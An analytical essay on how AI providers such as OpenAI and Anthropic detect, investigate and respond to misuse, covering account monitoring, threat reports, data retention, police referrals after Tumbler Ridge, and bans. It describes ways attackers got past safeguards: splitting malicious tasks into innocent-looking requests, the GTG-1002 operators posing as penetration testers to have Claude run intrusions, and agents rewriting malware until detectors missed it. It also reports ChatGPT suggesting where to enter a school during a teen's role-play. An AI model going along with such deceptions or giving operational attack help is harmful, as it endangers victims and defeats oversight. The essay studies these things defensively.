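Suppose a man asks a chatbot to design a logo for a dating agency, translate messages into Indonesian and write a polite letter about an unpaid fee. An honest business could need all of these, so a classifier that checks each request separately has no good basis for blocking any of them. But if the agency doesn't exist and nobody owes the fee, the answers together give him much of what he needs for a fraud.

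OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which scammers very probably ran from Cambodia. They used ChatGPT to make a logo for a fake dating service and to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One of them pasted in a letter that told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200.)

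According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of the threats the company sees involve requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. When ChatGPT refused to write malicious programs for some Russian-speaking criminals, they asked instead for pieces of code that also have ordinary uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

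### What account monitoring adds

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a certain kind of request is twice as common among fraudsters as among other customers. Seeing it once raises the chance of fraud to about 2 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. If an account shows n such signs and they are independent, the odds of fraud become

2ⁿ / 99,999

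The chance is then about 1 per cent after ten signs, 57 per cent after 17 and 91 per cent after 20.

In practice, signs of misuse aren't independent. A genuine dating agency that needs a logo probably needs translations too, so the second request adds little evidence of misuse. Investigators have to look for combinations that honest customers rarely produce.

Providers can find some misuse by linking one account's conversations over time. OpenAI noticed that a Russian-speaking malware developer kept returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than an occasional experiment.

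Some misuse becomes visible only when investigators compare accounts. OpenAI found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to be used for a single task, such as configuring a private network or converting a browser extension. Many of them were active in the same narrow time windows. Any one of these accounts might have belonged to an ordinary programmer, but the activity across them looked like the work of a team.

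Nobody can read every conversation, so providers also use summaries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed and what harm had resulted or could result. They added the scores for these three factors instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet.

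Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from outside the company. In one of OpenAI's cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords. In another, OpenAI used Anthropic's public report on an influence operation to link that operation to someone whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

Human investigators can learn more by following such leads beyond the provider's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli institute. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index that rated Russia's "sovereignty" favourably.

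Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies building applications on hosted models should keep their own logs, because some attacks will get past any filter. The logs would record, for instance, which documents and tool results the model received, to help investigators reconstruct what happened.

A pattern takes time to build up. In the example above, the provider has answered 16 suspicious requests by the time the 17th makes fraud more likely than not. It could act after ten, but then about 99 of every 100 accounts it acted against would be innocent. If the provider has a person check first, the user may get many more answers while the case waits.

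Attackers can break in and take control in that time. In September 2026, Anthropic described a case where criminals used one stolen developer token, a digital key, to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigator who found this the next morning could still close the account and warn the victim, but couldn't prevent the break-in.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail a campaign that only a pattern of requests revealed. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

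The operators chose the targets, and software they had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses in the target's systems, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting to attacking and to decide which data to take. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

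The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing clients' defences. They made this story more believable by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, while their software, not Claude, kept track of the whole attack.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. The group also appeared to have passed lasting access to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove that access. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

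GTG-1002's request rate and the number of techniques it used would have been poor guides to its risk. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, too fast for a person typing, but an honest programmer's automated tools can be just as fast. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the techniques in the catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores (a correlation of 0.27). GTG-1002 was distinguished by how it chained techniques together, which Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect.

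There is good reason to doubt Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which it based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic sees only what happens in Claude. If the operators spent weeks building their software or checking results elsewhere, little of that time would appear in its records. They had a lot to check, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The human share could therefore be considerably larger than 10 to 20 per cent.

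Anthropic also didn't name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own systems. It may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but outsiders have to trust its account. The company has a commercial interest in that account, since it recommends in the same report that security teams use AI for defence. An X user quoted in The National (2026) responded to Anthropic's September 2026 report by complaining that the company makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The September report does include technical traces for some cases, so parts of it are easier to check.

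In that later report, Anthropic says that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it. Sharing traces of known malware after an investigation is therefore less useful for a provider to do, because the attackers may already have changed the malware.

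### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and by October 2025 had reported acting against more than 40 networks. A typical case study covers who the users seem to be, how they behaved, what they got from the model and what effect their activity had. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises a report from 8 October 2026. The table compares one case from that report with three earlier ones.

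| Published | Who | Use of ChatGPT | Effect, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developer | Writing and debugging parts of programs that steal passwords | No evidence of abilities unavailable elsewhere |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency in Cambodia | Advertising, translation, messages to victims and daily business reports | Possibly hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day |
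| August 2026 | Russian operators of the supposed Israeli institute | Promoting the institute | Apparently small audiences |
| October 2026 | Russian operators of a front research centre in Latin America | Mainly writing internal reports to a superior | Category 5, a rating OpenAI had not given to any operation it disrupted before |

OpenAI often knows about these operations because the users described them to ChatGPT. In isolated cases, workers in the Cambodian scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later had it edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

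Such documents can reveal harm outside ChatGPT, but they aren't reliable evidence of how much harm was done. People who write to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success, and OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't verify the scammers' figures. It sometimes has better evidence. For example, the FBI and at least one impersonated firm had publicly warned about a group that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams.

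### Why the reports give no detection rate

The reports describe only cases that the provider found. If M is the number of operations that misuse a model and D is the share the provider detects, the number it finds is

F = D × M

The forty networks OpenAI found could be 80 per cent of 50 or 1 per cent of 4,000. Publishing a larger count wouldn't show what share it found either. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports, but readers can't work out from that figure how many accounts it misses.

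The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of misuse. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report because they were the most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts with enough detail for their analysis. Careless users are probably overrepresented in all these reports, since a scammer who tells a chatbot what he is doing is easier to catch.

This makes trends hard to interpret. In Guru and colleagues' data, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1 per cent in the second. They believe attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better detection could even explain all of it. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose by a factor of 2.5, from about 0.50 to 1.28. The same increase would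 appear if attackers hadn't changed but Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts and no better at finding the others.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. If OpenAI counts only the scam attempts it detects, and detects a third of them, the two uses are equally common.

An absence of detected cases is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that there was little misuse or that monitoring missed skilled attackers. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case, and says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to help with cyberattacks. That may well be right, but Fable 5 came out only in June and was then unavailable for more than two weeks, which left little time to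 find misuse.

### How to measure what monitoring misses

A provider could estimate how much misuse its monitoring team detects by planting test accounts. Testers would use these accounts to carry out simulated frauds, or attacks on computers set up for the purpose, without telling the team which accounts were theirs. The provider could then record how many accounts the team found, how long this took and how many answers each account received before it was found. If the team found 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misuse the testers had thought of.

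Outside reviewers could instead examine a random sample of accounts, including those that monitoring had never flagged. But harmful accounts are rare. If one in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none, and reviewers would have to examine a million to expect ten. They could save work by sampling accounts with moderately suspicious scores more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. They would still find some accounts as hard to judge as the provider's own staff do, and would miss some harmful ones too.

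Cases discovered by others can also help estimate how much misuse a provider detects. Suppose security companies uncover 20 operations that used a model, and the provider had already found five of them. If the two searches were independent, the provider's detection rate would be about 25 per cent. But careless operators are easier for everyone to find, so this method probably overestimates the rate. Several of OpenAI's cases overlap with operations that security companies were tracking, so some of the data needed for such an estimate already exists.

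### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider can compare exchanges only if it stores them, but some business customers insist on zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. When it released Fable 5, it began requiring all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, including on other companies' clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers who have chosen zero retention get an error when they try to use a model that requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

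Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company requires data retention because it wants to detect successful jailbreaks quickly and needs stored conversations to study them. Anthropic admitted that the requirement "carries real costs for us with customers". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic also argued that some misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring the traffic.

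Storing requests for thirty days would have been enough for some known cases. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used his stolen key for about three weeks. But if a user makes one suspicious request every five weeks, the provider will never have two in storage at once unless it keeps flagged exchanges for longer.

Customers objected mainly because their conversations contain other people's secrets. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned professionals who handle sensitive documents in those fields about the rule. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log all human access, but neither promise helps a law firm that has assured a client that nobody else will hold the documents.

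A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", which allows it to keep some data longer. The commenter also noted that a coding agent's traffic can include practically all the code a company is working on.

In September, after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers would store the monitoring data in cloud accounts they control and decide who reviews flagged activity. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention, so Anthropic also risked losing customers to a competitor. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic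 gave up these customers' records before the replacement was ready.

The compromise should work reasonably well when a thief steals a company's key, because the company wants to catch the thief. It is weaker against an organised group that poses as an ordinary business, since the group would control both the records and the review. Anthropic can reduce this risk by checking customers before giving them the option. *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says customers need Anthropic's express authorisation to use models such as Fable 5.1 without the 30-day rule.

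Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to use people's prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and that automated systems and human reviewers monitor what users do.

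## What a provider does after an account is flagged

A provider can respond badly to a flagged account even when the flag was right. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a Canadian teenager who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT, but it didn't tell the police. About eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From a warning to a police report

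The table lists the responses that OpenAI has described for ChatGPT, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Who decides | Standard | Can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, or an end to the chat | Software | A request for sexual material about children, or signs of a fixation on violence | Unclear |
| Restriction, such as more cautious answers or a temporary suspension | Probably software in most cases | Warning signs in recent chats, repeated ended chats, or a prediction that the user is under 18 | Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age |
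| Ban | Trained reviewers | A serious or repeated breach of the usage policy | Yes, by appeal to OpenAI |
| Ban on related accounts | OpenAI, after it finds a bannable offence | Evidence that the same user holds them | Yes, by appeal to OpenAI |
| Report to the police | Specialist reviewers and legal staff | An "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others | Not with OpenAI once the police have the report |

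Several of the milder responses are new. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with people who seem to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. On 16 November, OpenAI added a warning for people who ask for sexual material involving children. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the warning directs them to specialised support and comes with a 24-hour suspension, and that repeated violations lead to a permanent ban.

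Bans for violence usually follow human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI also tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Identity checks would make it easier to prevent this.

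OpenAI reviews appeals itself. An appeal can correct a reviewer's misreading of a joke or a piece of fiction, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the rule is unreasonable. Appealing a 24-hour suspension may also take longer than the suspension.

Providers can also alert a teenager's parents. Parents who link their account to their teenager's may get an alert if OpenAI's system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In July 2026 OpenAI extended these alerts to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports. However, CNA cites an October report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

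OpenAI has much more discretion over reporting threats of violence to the authorities than over reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house for such reports. For threats of violence, OpenAI applies its own standard. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes the company as saying that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy.

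### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, according to the police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to her former secondary school, where she killed five students and an educator before killing herself. The attack injured 27 other people.

OpenAI doesn't dispute the main facts about her first account. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that the company came forward after the shooting to say its staff had flagged her behaviour but not gone to the police. OpenAI also admitted she got around its ban with a second account, which it found only after the attack.

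The account of the internal debate comes mainly from unnamed sources. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that Van Rootselaar described gun violence over several days. According to the investigation, some employees thought this might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived being shot in the head and neck, says that 12 employees argued for contacting the Canadian authorities.

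The families' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that Van Rootselaar resumed the same conversations on her second account, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026).

The word "planning" matters because OpenAI defends its decision by saying it had not identified credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave this explanation in November 2026 to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls in 2024. HeadTopics wrongly dates the Canadian attack to January, so its summary needs some caution. An automated label is weak evidence of what the conversations contained, since a classifier can apply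 it to fiction, but the people who read them were reportedly alarmed too.

OpenAI may have applied its standard correctly. If she had no date in mind in June 2025, an attack eight months away was hardly imminent. In that case the standard itself was at fault, because it is better suited to a person about to leave the house with a gun than to one who returns to the subject for months.

Outsiders can't settle this because they haven't read the conversations. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says provincial officials asked to see the conversations and OpenAI refused.

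In February OpenAI told Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, in a letter that it had changed its referral procedure for violent cases over the previous several months and would strengthen it further. By April it described its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. It kept the words "imminent and credible", so the revision changed how reviewers assess the evidence more than it changed the formal standard.

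OpenAI says that under the new rules it would refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police, but it says this knowing how the case ended. To judge whether the new rules are better, we would also need to know how many accounts like hers OpenAI would refer under them, and how many of those belong to people who will never hurt anyone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in late April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that a few days later OpenAI published a long post about community safety that didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

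On 29 April, victims' families and a survivor filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco against OpenAI and Altman. They chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and relatives of a child killed in British Columbia often can't recover anything. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits in early September. The Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Premier Eby called it inexcusable for OpenAI to walk away from mediation.

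British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and claim that both are liable for a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repetition.

The province also claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. This will probably be harder to prove than the failure to call. The police would have needed grounds to act on conversations from June, and the effect of their action would have had to last until February.

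### What OpenAI counts and what it leaves out

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Type of report or request | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content reported to NCMEC | 126,226 |
| Government requests for user data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency government requests | 28 |

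OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day. It counted slightly fewer pieces of content than reports, so at least a few hundred reports must have had no separately counted piece of content. The number of reports doesn't show how many people OpenAI reported, because one person can be the subject of several. It also doesn't show how many reports led the police to a child in danger.

The figure for violence is much smaller. In its 30 October post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which is a little more than two a day.

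Referrals to the police still seem to have increased greatly. Mint reports, again from the *Journal*'s sources, that OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. If the third quarter is typical, it now refers over 800 a year, at least 27 times as many. Some of the increase may come from having more users or from a different way of counting, and the older figure is unofficial. But a change of this size probably means OpenAI has become much more willing to refer cases to the police.

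The total doesn't show whether the additional referrals were justified. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, the share of cases with a specific target, the number of arrests or charges, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations the referrals came from. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it banned or paused, or how many chats it ended.

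The two most important missing figures are how many of the 200 people OpenAI reported were judged dangerous after a police investigation, and how many accounts its reviewers examined but decided not to report. Readers could use the first to estimate how often OpenAI reports someone needlessly. If OpenAI published the second, which would have included Van Rootselaar's account, outsiders could at least ask to check a sample of those decisions.

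OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who is accused of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

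If those 54 days ended on 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June. The referral must have come before the arrest, so it can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies is valid whether or not his client is guilty. A violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just proposed a role-play. An investigator who sees only the user's messages may overestimate or underestimate the threat.

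OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or error rates.

OpenAI's new classifier for images of child abuse flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52), which agrees with the company's description of "twice as likely". But without the totals, the share of flagged images that were abusive could have risen from 5 to 10 per cent or from 50 to 96 per cent. At 10 per cent, reviewers would still spend most of their time on false positives, while at 96 per cent they would see hardly any.

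### How certain should a provider be before it calls the police?

The argument for reporting more people starts from how bad a missed attack is. Let q be the chance that a flagged person will carry out an attack, e the chance that a police visit would prevent it, V the harm of the attack, and C the harm of a visit to someone who was never going to attack anyone. On average, a report does more good than harm if

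q × e × V > (1 − q) × C

Suppose an attack is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and a visit would prevent one attack in four. Then anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of attacking is worth reporting. These numbers are invented, but an attack is so much worse than a needless visit that the threshold stays low across a wide range of assumptions. OpenAI's old standard seems to have required far more certainty.

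A lower threshold also gives the police more time. Newsmax describes Florida court records about Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty to killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024. In the two hours before the shooting, he asked how the country would react to an attack at the university, how certain guns worked and when the student union was busiest. A reviewer who waited for strong evidence of imminent violence would have had at most two hours to read it, identify him and reach the local police. OpenAI did not give the police an account believed to be his until after the attack. The company denies that ChatGPT encouraged him.

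The main weakness of this argument is that e and C change as the number of reports rises. If police receive so many reports that they have only a few minutes for each, the chance that a report prevents an attack might fall from one in four to one in a hundred. The threshold would then rise from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 100, and many of the additional reports would do more harm than good.

YouTube made a version of this argument to the Southport Inquiry. Alexander Rawle, its head of UK public policy, called it impractical to refer to the police every hateful comment and video that YouTube removes, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. He is surely right, but this is a poor defence of OpenAI's old practice. Thirty referrals a year, or even 800, spread over several countries, won't inundate the police. A provider can report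 far more people than OpenAI did in 2025 and still be very selective.

A needless police visit can also do serious harm. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued in the summer of 2025 that users deserved more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress of a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced. Some people have good reason to fear the police even if they have done nothing wrong. The Brazilian farmer lost 54 days of freedom and may be innocent, although if he is guilty, the referral may have saved his son's life.

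Hoaxes are another risk. Futurism asked how OpenAI would deal with people who impersonate someone and type violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home. Reporting on less evidence would make such hoaxes easier. Futurism also asked how the company works out where a user is, since a report with the wrong address sends the police to a stranger.

Police referrals may also discourage people from asking for help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he is too ashamed to tell a doctor. If he expects the provider to call the police, he may tell nobody, and the chatbot can't direct him to a mental health service. OpenAI accepted similar reasoning when it decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police. People planning an attack may become more careful too, which would make them harder to detect. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for chatbots,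 so it is hard to say how much weight they deserve.

At the same meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff reviewed about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals. In one case, the company had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas spent hours having ChatGPT role-play an attack on his school. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun, and ChatGPT suggested where to enter. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him.

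As far as employees know, the Texan hasn't hurt anyone, but that doesn't show that the decision not to report was right. If people who behave like this have a 1 in 100 chance of attacking, 99 out of 100 decisions not to report them will look fine afterwards, and the remaining one may be followed by several deaths. A map of a real school and a gun in the user's own hands are also evidence from outside the fiction, so "it was only role-play" is a weak reason for not reporting.

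A lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI used in 2025 therefore seems justified, at least where there are such signs of access to a weapon or a real target. It is much less clear that the company should report everyone who talks about violence at length. In doubtful cases, a parent or someone else close to the user may be a better first contact than the police. In April OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could notify. This works only if users have named someone in advance, and notifying the contact would be dangerous if that person were the intended victim.

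Lawsuits push the company only toward reporting more people, which gives it good reason to report too many. In 2025 it had commercial reasons to report too few. The families of people killed in an attack the company missed can sue for large sums, and their cases are widely publicized. A family whose teenager got a needless visit from the police has much less reason to sue or contact a newspaper, and may not even learn what the provider reported. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users plan violence.

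### Banning the wrong people

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a firm called Belo. The suspension was a false positive, the opposite of OpenAI's mistake in Tumbler Ridge.

Anthropic probably made a single decision that covered all of the more than 60 employees, since it is very unlikely to have made that many separate mistakes about one firm at the same time. Banning related accounts works against a fraudster because it removes all his accounts at once, but for the same reason a single error can deprive a whole company of a tool its staff rely on.

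Suppose a provider wrongly flags one user in 10,000 each month. If it suspends only the flagged user, a firm with 60 users will have one of them lose access in about 0.6 per cent of months, or once every 14 years on average. If it suspends the whole firm, all 60 will lose access just as often. Under the second policy, a provider with 10,000 such customers would wrongly suspend about 60 firms a month.

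An appeal helps only if someone answers it quickly. A week's wait may annoy a private user, but it may force a firm that has built its products on the model to stop serving its customers. Except where an attack is under way, the provider could reduce the damage by having a person contact the firm before suspending everyone who uses its account. An established business has an address and a payment history and is unlikely to disappear suddenly. A warning would give a dishonest firm time to copy its data and prepare new accounts, so contacting the firm first makes most sense when the suspected breach isn't urgent.

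### What a ban achieves when there are other models

Someone OpenAI bans can open another chatbot's website a minute later. The ban is therefore useful only to the extent that the other chatbot helps them less than OpenAI's would have, or that switching delays them.

This benefit can be small, as with the operation against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Chinese law enforcement's wider campaign to silence critics "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". An organisation like that has staff who can write the plan themselves or use another model, so losing ChatGPT would only be an inconvenience.

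Banning the user at the first refusal might even have been counterproductive, because OpenAI learned about the wider operation from status reports the user later submitted for editing. A provider can reasonably keep watching an account if the model is only correcting someone's prose, but not if it is helping to break into a hospital.

Violent people can also turn to other models. The Southport Inquiry reviewed a list of over 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers allegedly used AI, involving 11 different models. According to HeadTopics, a report by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. If that is right, an attacker who moved from ChatGPT to a typical competitor would get fewer answers, but he could keep trying models until he found one that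 helped him.

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to a terrorist, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or preventive purposes while leaving out operational detail. Fishman told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT wasn't surprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. Wide use helps explain the number of cases, but not a lower refusal rate.

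Bans are more useful when the model can do something its competitors can't. A criminal who loses access to the best model for finding security flaws has to use a worse one, as Zhipu's employees did when Fable's safeguards spoiled their results. This advantage lasts only until another provider offers an equally capable model with weaker controls, or a developer publishes the weights of one.

For somebody like Van Rootselaar, the model's abilities probably mattered less than OpenAI's record of what she had been writing, since people carried out school shootings long before chatbots existed. Nobody else had that record, and banning her made no use of it. She learned from the ban that the company had noticed her, while the police and her school still knew nothing about the conversations.

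## The argument that a developer's own controls are not governance

A developer's own controls are open to the objection that they aren't governance, however well they work. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own standard for reporting violent users to the police, applied it to Jesse Van Rootselaar's account and later decided how to change it. The new standard may well be good, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies it.

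### What governance and independence mean

In this section, governing a company means setting rules for its conduct, checking whether it follows them and having the power to enforce them. An engineering control is a technical measure built into a service to prevent, limit or detect certain uses.

A speed limiter in a lorry is an engineering control. The law that requires it, the inspector who tests it and the court that fines an owner for disconnecting it are governance. A haulage firm that chooses to fit the same limiter slows its lorries just as effectively, but it can remove the limiter in a busy week without asking anyone.

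The argument concerns governance in the strict sense, but the word also has a looser meaning that covers a company's own board and procedures. A developer's controls can clearly be part of governance in this looser sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses both senses. Its "Governance" chapter covers staff roles, internal complaints and changes to the policy, but the document also says that its safety recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers.

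Whoever judges a safeguard is independent if they don't depend solely on the company being judged. Independence has five parts, and a judge can have some without the others. The table applies them to the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months.

| Part of independence | Question | Anthropic's rules for its reviewers |
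|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the judge? | Anthropic does, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the choice |
| Money | Does the judge's income depend on the company? | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies |
| Information | What can the judge see? | Anthropic's own report with very few redactions, and answers to some follow-up questions |
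| Authority to stop | Can the judge halt or change anything? | No |
| Freedom to publish | Can the judge tell the public? | Yes, except for confidential information |

The trust is a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. In April, in version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Without such a request, Anthropic requires a review only if a report covers a model that could greatly speed up research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

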